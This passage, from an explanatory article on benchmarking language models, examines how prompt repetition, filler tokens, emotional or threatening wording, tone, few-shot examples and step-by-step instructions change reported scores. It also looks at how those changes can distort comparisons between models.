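| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

With one copy, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Sonnet 4.5 by 43.2 to 36.8 per cent, a gap of 6.4 points. With ten copies, it leads by 60.3 to 42.7 per cent, a gap of 17.6 points, nearly three times as large. This is an interaction like the one between the invented models A and B, except that here the prompt changes only how much better one model appears to be at this arithmetic, not which model appears better.

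Gemini 2.5 Pro goes from 3.6 points behind Opus 4.5 to half a point ahead with ten copies of the question. That lead is three answers out of 600, which is well within noise, and the original deficit may be noise too. Greenblatt's p-values imply that the random error in a change of gap between two of these models is typically about 2.5 points. The gap with Sonnet grew by 11.2 points, far more than that, but the shift against Opus was only 4.1 points and could plausibly be luck.

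The reversal in the last column is much larger. Gemini 3 Pro leads Opus 4.5 by 6.4 points with the plain prompt but trails it by 26.9 with filler. Filler cut Gemini's score from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent, while most of the other strong models gained. Greenblatt doesn't give a cause. Filler evidently doesn't always hurt the model, since counting to 300 raised its score on the competition problems from 46.1 to 53.3. Perhaps numbers right after an arithmetic expression get mixed up with it, or perhaps they disrupt the format of the reply. Until someone checks the wrong answers for a cause, the score of 31.8 per cent is poor evidence about the model's arithmetic.

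### Hidden ability, extra computation or a repaired layout?

Even if a gain from repetition reveals an ability the model already had, it doesn't show what had held the model back. The full stops and the filler tokens help answer this because they lengthen the prompt without repeating its content, which separates the effect of extra computation from the effect of processing the problem twice.

For NameIndex and similar tasks, the cause seems to be the layout, since extra length had no effect while a second copy of the list greatly improved accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's 21 per cent was therefore evidence that the model did badly when the list came before the question and appeared only once, not good evidence that it couldn't pick out the 25th name.

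In mental arithmetic, by contrast, Opus 4.5 gained 13.0 points from ten copies of the question and 11.9 from filler alone, so most of the benefit came from having more tokens to compute with, whatever they were. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what happens at the filler tokens. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 54 to about 72 per cent on questions that add a number to a fact, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36.

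Filler helped only when it came after the question, as causal attention would predict, since tokens before the question can't use information from it. Brauer and colleagues then translated the model's internal numbers at the filler tokens into words and digits, and often found intermediate results there, such as the age in a question like the one about Mozart. To check that the model used these results, they took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the internal numbers at the filler tokens from one question to the other. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the answer to the question the numbers were copied from 13 per cent of the time. In those cases, the answer depended on a fact that was not in the text of the question the model was given, so the fact must have come from the filler.

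These results don't show that repetition helps only by giving a model more computation. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on Greenblatt's arithmetic from ten copies and a statistically insignificant 1.2 from filler. For that model, either seeing the problem again helps or the model can't make use of filler. The effect also depends on the task, so a tester can't assume that a model's response to repetition on one benchmark will hold on another. DeepSeek V3 gained from repetition but not from full stops in the Google tests, gained from filler in the study by Brauer and colleagues, and gained almost nothing from repetition or filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic, where each problem needs at least five operations. GPT-4o also did better with doubled prompts in the Google tests but didn't improve on the arithmetic.

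Giving a model ten copies of the question is a fair way to look for the most it can work out without writing anything down. That limit hardly matters to most buyers, though. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems when Greenblatt let it write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so neither 45 nor 51 per cent is a good guide to how it would do in ordinary use.

### Results on newer models

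Several studies from 2026 repeated these tests. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a full second copy of the question raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 66.9 to 68.5 per cent over seven benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 84.2 to 87.3, even though the model had plenty of room to write out its working, but its MMLU score fell from 62.5 to 60.3. MMLU scores also fell for Gemma 4 E4B, a newer model, from 74.0 to 72.9, but rose slightly for Llama 3.2-3B, from 54.1 to 54.8. The record of 47 wins and no losses therefore doesn't extend to every model and benchmark.

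PARTREP's own method repeats only part of the prompt. A small added program picks out the roughly 15 per cent of tokens that would be hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text, and these are repeated at the end. With this much shorter addition, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 68.3 per cent, almost as much as with a full copy, and its MMLU score rose to 63.2 instead of falling. Repeating randomly chosen tokens helped much less, which is further evidence that the repeated content matters and not just the extra length. However, the method introduces the selected tokens with the words "Pay attention to these key tokens", so some of the gain could come from that instruction.

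*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition with and without reasoning on Qwen2.5-32B. Over five text benchmarks, repeating the question added 3.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 0.7 when it allowed reasoning, which agrees with the Google result. For questions about pictures, repeating both the picture and the question raised the average score of all 12 models tested, including GPT-5.4 mini (by 1.7 points), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3) and Gemini 3 Flash (1.1). In a separate test on a 32-billion-parameter model, however, the gain on picture questions was about the same whether or not the prompt allowed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can restate a question in its written reasoning but can't reprocess a picture there with the question in view.

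Extra computation plays a part here too. For one model, placing a blank white image between two copies of the question raised its average on reasoning tasks by 1.6 points over two copies alone. Another model gained just 0.1 points from the same image. But repetition helps the three commercial models by such similar amounts that it would barely affect a comparison between them. GPT-5.4 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.6 points without repetition and by about 3 with it.

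Akhmedova's *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter* reports the broadest rerun of the Google experiment, done for orq.ai, a company that sells tools for working with language models. It covered 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of 170 comparisons between a plain prompt and some form of repetition, 100 showed a significant improvement and 15 a significant decline. Thirteen of the 15 declines were in models with reasoning switched on.

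These figures need some caution. The article counts drops of two and three points as significant, which is hard to reconcile with runs of only 100 questions. It also gives GPT-5.4's plain score on MiddleMatch as 26 per cent in one place and 47 in another. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is probably too large for such errors to explain, at least on the list tasks. On NameIndex, a second copy added an average of 46.0 points for models without reasoning and 10.4 for models with it. Doubling every prompt would therefore raise the non-reasoning models' scores on that task by about 36 points more, on average. On ARC, which has ordinary science questions, the two groups' average changes differed by less than a point.

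## Emphasis, threats, rewards and tone

People often add claims like "This is very important to my career" to their prompts, along with threats, promises of money, compliments and insults. These additions contain nothing that could help solve the problem, whereas repeating the question at least gives the model a second copy to work from. Most of them have little effect on a model's average score, but a few wordings strongly affect a few models.

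### How a small gain became 115 per cent

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, wrote eleven sentences based on theories from psychology and added them to the end of ordinary prompts, a method they called EmotionPrompt. The sentences included "This is very important to my career", "You'd better be sure" and several that offered encouragement. They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on Instruction Induction and 115 per cent on BIG-Bench.

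The paper's own results show a much smaller gain than the second figure, which suggests that scores more than doubled. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert level. The six models averaged 10.16 with prompts written by people. Adding an emotional sentence raised this to 10.61 on average, and to 11.92 if one counts only the best sentence.

The 115 per cent appears to be the average of two relative gains for the best sentence: a 17 per cent rise, from 10.16 to 11.92, and a 213 per cent rise, from 2.39 to 7.47, on prompts written by an automatic method called APE. (The same calculation for Instruction Induction gives exactly 8 per cent.) Most of the 115 per cent therefore comes from the APE prompts, where the models scored so close to chance that a gain of five points tripled their score.

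Some of the gain is also luck, because the best of eleven sentences was picked after seeing the scores. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) recalculated the gain for the average sentence as 4.42 per cent on BIG-Bench, less than half a point on the benchmark's scale.

Some of the sentences contained instructions as well as emotional appeals. The one that worked best on BIG-Bench combined a claim that the task was vital to the user's career with requests for a confidence score and a short explanation of the answer. The sentence with only the career claim worked best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench.

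Li and colleagues also looked at qualities other than accuracy. They asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's replies to 30 questions. The ratings were 10.9 per cent higher on average with emotional prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out false answers, emotional prompts raised ChatGPT's average share of informative answers from 53 to 68 per cent, but lowered that share from 32 to 5 per cent for Vicuna, an open model.

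### Threats, tips and a sick mother

In August 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School published *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a test with more repetition and harder questions. They compared a plain prompt with eight others on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, and ran each question 25 times with each prompt.

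Six of the eight additions were single sentences. Two offered the model a tip, of a thousand dollars or a trillion; three threatened to punch it, report it to HR or kick a puppy; and one said that the question was very important to the user's career. The other two additions were longer. One was an email between two colleagues saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. The other told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would earn a billion dollars for doing a good job.

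The average effects were mostly negligible. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt across both benchmarks, 15 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about four at the 5 per cent threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but most were small. The career sentence, for example, changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 4 points. Fourteen of the 15 differences involved the two Gemini models, and none involved GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

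The story about the sick mother raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by close to 10 points and produced no comparable gain for any other model. Including it in every prompt would therefore have raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by several points relative to the other models. It's unclear what caused the gain, because the story combines a role, a reward, a threat and a hint to check one's work, and nobody has tested those parts separately.

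The email lowered scores, sharply for both Gemini models on MMLU-Pro. Meincke and colleagues read the replies and found that the models were responding to the email instead of answering the question, so a low score with this prompt is not evidence that the model knows less engineering.

### Large swings behind a flat average

Scores on single questions changed much more than the averages did. Changing the prompt raised a model's success rate on one GPQA Diamond question by 36 points and lowered it on one MMLU-Pro question by 35. Luck can produce swings of this size, so they don't show that threats or tips suit particular questions.

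A model that gets a question right half the time, whatever the prompt, will average 12.5 right answers in 25 trials, but 9 or 16 would not be unusual. The difference in accuracy between two such sets of trials has a standard error, or typical random error, of about 14 percentage points. Accuracy will rise by 36 points or more by chance in about one in 130 comparisons. Testing five models with eight altered prompts on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond makes 7,920 comparisons. If only a tenth of these involve questions that the model gets right about half the time, chance should produce about six rises that large even if the prompts have no effect.

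An earlier test with more trials found differences too large to be due to chance. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (March 2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the GPQA Diamond questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They ran each question 100 times with each wording, which cuts the standard error to at most 7 points. GPT-4o scored 61 points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another question.

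These swings may have nothing to do with politeness. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the model almost always gave whichever answer was even slightly more probable. If two answers are nearly tied, a small change of wording can switch the model from one to the other, so a swing of 60 points would not be surprising.

The swings also largely cancel out. The ten largest in one direction add up to 3.2 questions' worth of right answers and the ten largest in the other to 4.0, so together they change the average over 198 questions by less than half a point. Neither wording gave GPT-4o a significant overall advantage. GPT-4o-mini did better with "Please" on one of Meincke and colleagues' three measures, the share of questions it got right in most trials. Removing the formatting instruction had a larger effect, cutting the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 trials by 8.6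 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

This cancelling is reassuring for someone ranking models on a long benchmark. But a company that asks a model the same few questions thousands of times a day could get results that depend heavily on a word that makes no difference to the benchmark score.

Some of this variation may be predictable. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose one of six emotional openings for each question. Its gains over prompts without emotion were modest, but more reliable than those from using the same emotion throughout. Meincke and colleagues, however, concluded that there was no reliable way to tell which prompt would help with which question.

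### Attempts to repeat the gains

Zhao and colleagues also tested fixed emotional openings, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They ran three open models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, on six benchmarks ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The openings usually changed accuracy little. On GSM8K mathematics problems, for instance, DeepSeek scored 94.97 per cent with the plain prompt and between 94.62 and 95.42 per cent with the six emotions. Results varied more on a test of social reasoning, where feelings may be relevant to the question, but no emotion was consistently best. Openings written by people had about the same effect as those written by a language model.

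In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) tested emotional wording along with five other prompting techniques. The other five were asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the model that it was an expert, repeating the task, having the model rephrase the question, and describing the user as well or poorly educated. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, and the open models Llama 3, Vicuna and BLOOM. Almost none of the techniques made a statistically significant difference.

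The 2024 preprint, which covered fewer models and five of the techniques, describes the method. Because many published benchmark questions contain errors, Vaugrante and colleagues hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five reasoning benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero, added a randomly chosen emotional sentence to each question, and checked the automatic marking by hand. Across all models and benchmarks, emotional sentences raised accuracy by about 1 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74). Calling the model an expert also added about 1 per cent. Repeating the task was the only technique that helped significantly, and it did so only for the Llama 3 models.

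This method could miss a moderate gain for a particular model. The largest rise from emotional wording was 8.7 points, for the smaller Llama 3 model on one benchmark, and it was not significant with 150 questions. The study also used different questions from the original papers and mostly newer models, although the final version included Vicuna and BLOOM, which Li and colleagues had tested in 2023. The results therefore show that the claimed gains don't carry over reliably, but they don't show that the original measurements were wrong.

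### Polite or rude?

Studies of politeness seem to contradict each other. According to later papers, Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that very rude prompts hurt GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4's scores followed no clear order. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent with very rude prompts and 80.8 per cent with very polite ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tried some of the same wordings on three other models and found that rudeness lowered scores slightly, if it had any effect. Dobariya and Kumar published two larger studies in 2026. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested seven tones on four models, and *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) repeated the test with step-by-step reasoning. All four studies in the table ran each question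 ten times in each tone.

| Study | Questions | Models | Effect of tone on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025 | 50 | GPT-4o | Very rude 4.0 points above very polite |
| Cai and colleagues, December 2025 | 1,446 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | Very rude usually lower, by less than 2 points over a whole subject area |
| Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026 | 570 | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite | Best and worst tones 1.3 to 12.5 points apart, depending on the model |
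| Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026 | 570 | The same four, told to reason step by step | Best and worst tones 0.8 to 3.0 points apart |

The number of questions accounts for much of the disagreement. The four-point gap in the first study is a difference of two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar found it statistically significant, but their test compared the ten runs with one another. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary on the same questions, but not whether the result would hold for other questions. Another set of 50 could easily have favoured politeness by two.

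The result did not last even on the same 50 questions. When Dobariya and Kumar ran them again in February 2026, GPT-4o scored 82.6 per cent with very rude prompts, 82.2 with very polite ones and 80.4 with neutral ones. Changing the questions reversed the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 8 points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the set of 50, but 3.9 points lower on the 570 questions from MMLU. Gemini gave effectively the same answers in all ten runs, so the extra runs added no information.

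Cai and colleagues used the most questions and based their statistics on differences between questions. Of their 54 comparisons within single subjects, four were significant, all in philosophy or law, and about three would be expected by chance. Across all the humanities questions, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, which is the strongest sign of a real effect in their data.

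GPT-5-nano was one of the two models most sensitive to tone on the MMLU questions. On the set of 50, it scored at least 99.2 per cent in every tone, but scores that high leave almost no room for a difference between tones. The MMLU questions were harder for it, so they could show a difference. The results on the set of 50 are therefore weak evidence that newer models have learned to ignore tone.

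| Model | Flattering | Polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

In the May 2026 study, GPT-5-nano led GPT-4o by about a point with neutral prompts but trailed it by eight with threats such as "I will destroy you". Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and GPT-5-nano its lowest. An evaluator who threatened or flattered every model would be measuring the models' reactions to that treatment as well as their knowledge. Ordinary politeness matters much less, since switching from neutral to polite prompts changed no model's score by more than about two points.

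The two models with large swings are small and cheap, and the swings disappeared when the instructions changed. When Kumar and Dobariya asked for step-by-step reasoning two months later, GPT-5-nano scored 86.4 per cent with the neutral prompt and 86.9 per cent with the threatening one. They had also rewritten the threats and insults, so the reasoning may not explain the change. The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may react differently.

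Tone may affect the style of a reply more than its accuracy. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 exchanges with five models on qualities such as clarity, depth and readability. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11 per cent, but the best tone was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. A politer or more readable reply can score higher on this scale without containing more correct information.

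### Why the wording might matter

The evidence is most direct for distraction, because Meincke and colleagues saw in the replies that the Gemini models were answering the email. Distraction explains some large losses but can't explain gains.

Certain tones may improve accuracy by making a model write longer answers, which gives it more computation. Kumar and Dobariya measured both length and accuracy, and found that longer answers were not consistently more accurate. GPT-4o was most accurate with the rude prompt, which produced its shortest answers, averaging 223 tokens against 270 for the neutral prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens with the polite prompt and 1,222 with the neutral one, but was slightly more accurate with the neutral one.

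The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their tone, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text", the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one requested a single letter. A shorter answer to the rude prompt may mean only that the model followed the instruction.

Longer reasoning helped on some questions. One was to find the best angle at which to fire a cannon from a moving truck. With the rude prompt, Flash Lite used 435 tokens and gave the textbook answer for a stationary cannon, 45 degrees. With the neutral prompt, it used 10,358 tokens and reached the right answer, 49 degrees. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. The scores imply that about eight others had the opposite result.

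One of the 25 questions was faulty because its options referred to numbered statements that were missing. With the rude prompt, the model replied that it could not determine the answer, and the grader marked it wrong. With the neutral prompt, the model guessed what the statements might have been, and the grader marked it correct. The neutral prompt's higher score on that question is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

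Another idea is that models imitate the care that people take. People tend to reply seriously to serious requests, so a model trained on their writing might work more carefully when the prompt sounds serious. None of these experiments tests that directly. Li and colleagues measured how much each word of a prompt influenced Flan-T5-Large, and found that words such as "confidence" and "success" had considerable influence. But a word can influence a model without improving its answers. Adding an emotional sentence lowered that model's average score on Instruction Induction from 25.3 to 22.9 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

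Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between quick and careful modes of reasoning. They base this on Flash Lite's response times, which varied by up to 40 per cent between tones. They call this explanation speculative, and response times don't show what the model did with the extra time.

### Capital letters and repeated commands

There is less evidence on emphasis itself. The experiments on threats, tips and emotions change what a sentence claims, so they don't isolate the effect of capitals or repeated commands. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of an emotion, for example from "I am angry" to "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry". On medical exam questions, the stronger versions changed accuracy only slightly and in no consistent direction. This is some reason to doubt that "EXTREMELY IMPORTANT" would affect accuracy much more than "important",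 but a statement about the user's mood is quite different from a command.

The effect of emphasis probably depends on what is emphasised. Stressing that a question is important gives the model nothing new to do, but stressing the format of the reply, as the Tülu 3 template does with its capitalised REMEMBER, could keep it from losing marks for formatting errors. An emphatic command to keep going may also change how long an agent works.

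A tester can check the effects of capitals and repetition with fairly little work by running four versions of the same format instruction: stated once in ordinary type, once in capitals, twice in ordinary type and twice in capitals. Keeping separate counts of the replies that the software can read and the replies that are correct would show whether a gain comes from better answers or better formatting.

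## Worked examples and instructions to reason

Unlike threats and compliments, solved examples and requests for written reasoning give a model material it can use to work out an answer, and they changed early language models' scores far more.

Few-shot examples are solved sample questions that a tester places in the prompt before the real one. A five-shot prompt has five of them, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Here is a zero-shot prompt for judging a film review:

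```
Review: I slept through the first half and cheered through the second.
Rating:
```

A model could sensibly continue with "3 out of 5", "mixed" or a whole paragraph. Two examples narrow the choice:

```
Review: Two good jokes in two hours.
Reason: The praise is small next to the complaint.
Rating: negative

Review: The plot is silly, but I would watch it again tomorrow.
Reason: The complaint is small next to the praise.
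Rating: positive

Review: I slept through the first half and cheered through the second.
Reason:
```

The examples show that an answer should be a short reason followed by one word, either "positive" or "negative". They also show that the task is to judge the reviewer's overall opinion, and that one way to do this is to weigh praise against complaints. Any of these could explain a higher score, and a model that gains only because it stops answering "mixed" has not become better at reading reviews.

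### Examples with wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated these effects by corrupting one part of the examples at a time. They tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Their prompts usually contained 16 examples, with answers but no reasoning.

Min and colleagues first replaced the correct answers with random ones, so that "Two good jokes in two hours" might be labelled "positive". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, though the drop should have been large if the models were learning from the examples how to judge a review. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so they also tried examples with only wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, these still gave GPT-J, an open model, 97 per cent of the usual gain. On classification, its scores dropped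 by nearly 10 per cent but were still better than with no examples.

Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example questions with random sentences from unrelated text lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Random words still worked better than no labels, so pairing a question with some answer seems to help too.

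For these models, then, the examples mostly showed what sort of text to expect and which answers to choose from. They helped more by clarifying the instructions than by teaching the task, so examples help a model less if it can already work out the format from a plain request. The result is limited because the models date from 2022 or earlier and had probably seen tasks like judging reviews many times in training. Examples with random answers can't teach a model a task it has never seen.

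### The same examples in a different order

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, changed only the order of the examples in a prompt. They tried all 24 orders of two positive and two negative film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders led to accuracy above 85 per cent and others to about 50, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many reviews the same label. Correcting for that bias raised scores considerably, but they still varied a lot with the order.

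A good order of examples for one model was often a bad order for another, so giving both the same examples in the same order may suit one and greatly lower the other's score. One order scored 88.7 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with a version half that size. The rankings of orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

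Larger models' scores varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation across sets and orders of examples was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's standard deviation was 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effects of ordering and choosing examples. It reports that well-chosen examples often do badly in a poor order, and that orders which work everywhere are hard to find.

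### Why "think step by step" raised scores

Examples can also show a model how to reason, but a single sentence of instruction can give much of the same benefit. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to each question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K.

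They compared 16 such sentences on MultiArith, including these:

| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Only sentences that encouraged reasoning helped, so the gain did not come from adding any text at all. The question about filling a 12-gallon tank with a pump shows why reasoning helps. A model that has to answer at once must convert gallons to litres and divide by the pump's speed before it produces its first word. If it writes "12 × 3.785 = 45.42 litres" first, it can read 45.42 from the text in the next step. The longer reply also lets it do more computation.

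The intermediate results probably matter more than the extra computation alone. In Greenblatt's tests, written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 far more than filler tokens did, though the reasoning could be much longer than the filler.

Some of the early gains did not come from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the "step by step" instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But 12.7 is far below chance, which suggests that many replies did not contain a usable yes or no. Kojima and colleagues also ran the test with a different phrase, "The answer is", to draw out the final answer. Accuracy was then 54.3 per cent without the reasoning instruction and 52.3 with it. On MultiArith, the gain was almost as large after the same change, with accuracy rising from 22.7 to 79.3 per cent.

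The paper also shows that examples help more when they include reasoning. The model scored 33.8 per cent on MultiArith when given eight examples from that test with bare answers, and 93.0 per cent when given eight with written solutions. The solutions had to fit the task. When the examples came from a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored only 27.0 per cent on MultiArith. The same examples helped more on AQUA-RAT, a mathematics test that is also multiple-choice, where they raised the score from 22.4 to 31.9 per cent.

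### What is left of these gains in newer models

Telling a model to think step by step does not always help. In the original experiments, the instruction did not improve answers to common-sense questions, and it was not effective in small models. GPT-4 gained little from it on two different kinds of task. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that GPT-4's scores on abstract pattern puzzles stayed level or fell. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) measured how well GPT-4's ratings matched people's. GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasons, or gave them after the rating. When the researchers explicitly required reasons first, it gave them first, but in one experiment the correlation with people's ratings was 0.15 lower than without any reasoning.

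The sentence probably adds little to a plain prompt for a reasoning model, but it may still cancel out another instruction. GPT-5-nano, for example, did better on Kumar and Dobariya's questions when a neutral prompt asked for steps than when it asked for a single letter. A tester could therefore narrow the gap between reasoning models and others by adding the sentence for every model, or widen it by asking for only a letter.

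Few-shot examples may even harm a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they consistently made R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, perform worse, and it advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. DeepSeek removed the examples from the prompts for three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, because the reasoning in them might hurt the model. The paper doesn't compare scores with and without examples, so the size of the effect is unclear. The harm can't have been severe on every benchmark, since R1 got the highest score in the paper's comparison on DROP, a reading test that kept its three examples.

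*Absurd World* (2026) tested a later version of R1 on reasoning problems set in worlds with ordinary and absurd rules. The model solved every problem without examples and between 88 and 98 per cent with them, depending on the rules. Examples also lowered the score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, from 89 to 67 per cent under one set of rules, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed at 97 per cent or above under all of them. Adding examples to every prompt would therefore have changed the gaps between these models considerably.

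*TEMPER* (2026) found a similar loss in twelve open models, most of them small. The models averaged 80.9 per cent on GSM8K when asked to reason without examples and 74.9 per cent with eight worked solutions. The paper suggests that the simple solutions restricted how the models reasoned. This seems plausible, since a model that would otherwise have checked its work may imitate a three-line solution instead. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, however.

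Worked examples often have little effect on stronger models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would turn out better. Three examples raised its accuracy from 57.7 to 57.9 per cent at low reasoning effort and lowered it from 61.1 to 60.4 at high effort. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about physical processes such as diffusion. With two examples, it improved on six of 18 tasks, did worse on eight and stayed the same on four. Its average fell by 1.6 points, on a scale where 0 is chance. Scores on individual tasks moved by as much as 20 points in either direction, so a test on only one task could have shown a large gain or a large loss.

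Examples still help current models when the prompt doesn't otherwise explain the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences of fruit names that traced a path through a hidden network. The models had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one, but were told only to complete the pattern. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting and replies limited to 16 tokens, accuracy rose substantially with the number of examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 per cent with 32. Shuffling the path in the real question lowered scores, which means the models were using the network and not just ruling out unlikely answers.

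Adding more worked examples to a prompt no longer reliably raises scores. Whether examples help now seems to depend on what the prompt leaves unspecified without them and how much reasoning the model is allowed to do.

### Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and 32 chains of thought

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report, gives Ultra's score as 90.04 per cent, against 89.8 for human experts and 86.4 for GPT-4, the previous best model. But Google tested Ultra with a much more elaborate procedure than the five-shot prompt used for GPT-4.

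For each question, Ultra generated 32 separate chains of thought, with some randomness. If enough of them agreed on an answer, that became the final answer. Otherwise, the software discarded all 32 and used the model's most probable answer without any reasoning. For example, if the threshold is 60 per cent and 20 of the 32 chains end in B, the final answer is B. If only 14 do, the model's immediate answer is used, even if it is D. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions kept apart from the test.

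The report also tested GPT-4 with this procedure, so a reader can compare the two models on equal terms in four ways:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Most probable answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common answer from 32 chains | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 chains, or the immediate answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

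GPT-4 leads in three rows and Ultra in one. Both models get the same treatment within each row, so the change in order is an interaction between model and treatment. Comparing Ultra's 90.0 with GPT-4's five-shot 86.4 also mixed treatments, which increased Ultra's lead from 2.7 points to 3.6.

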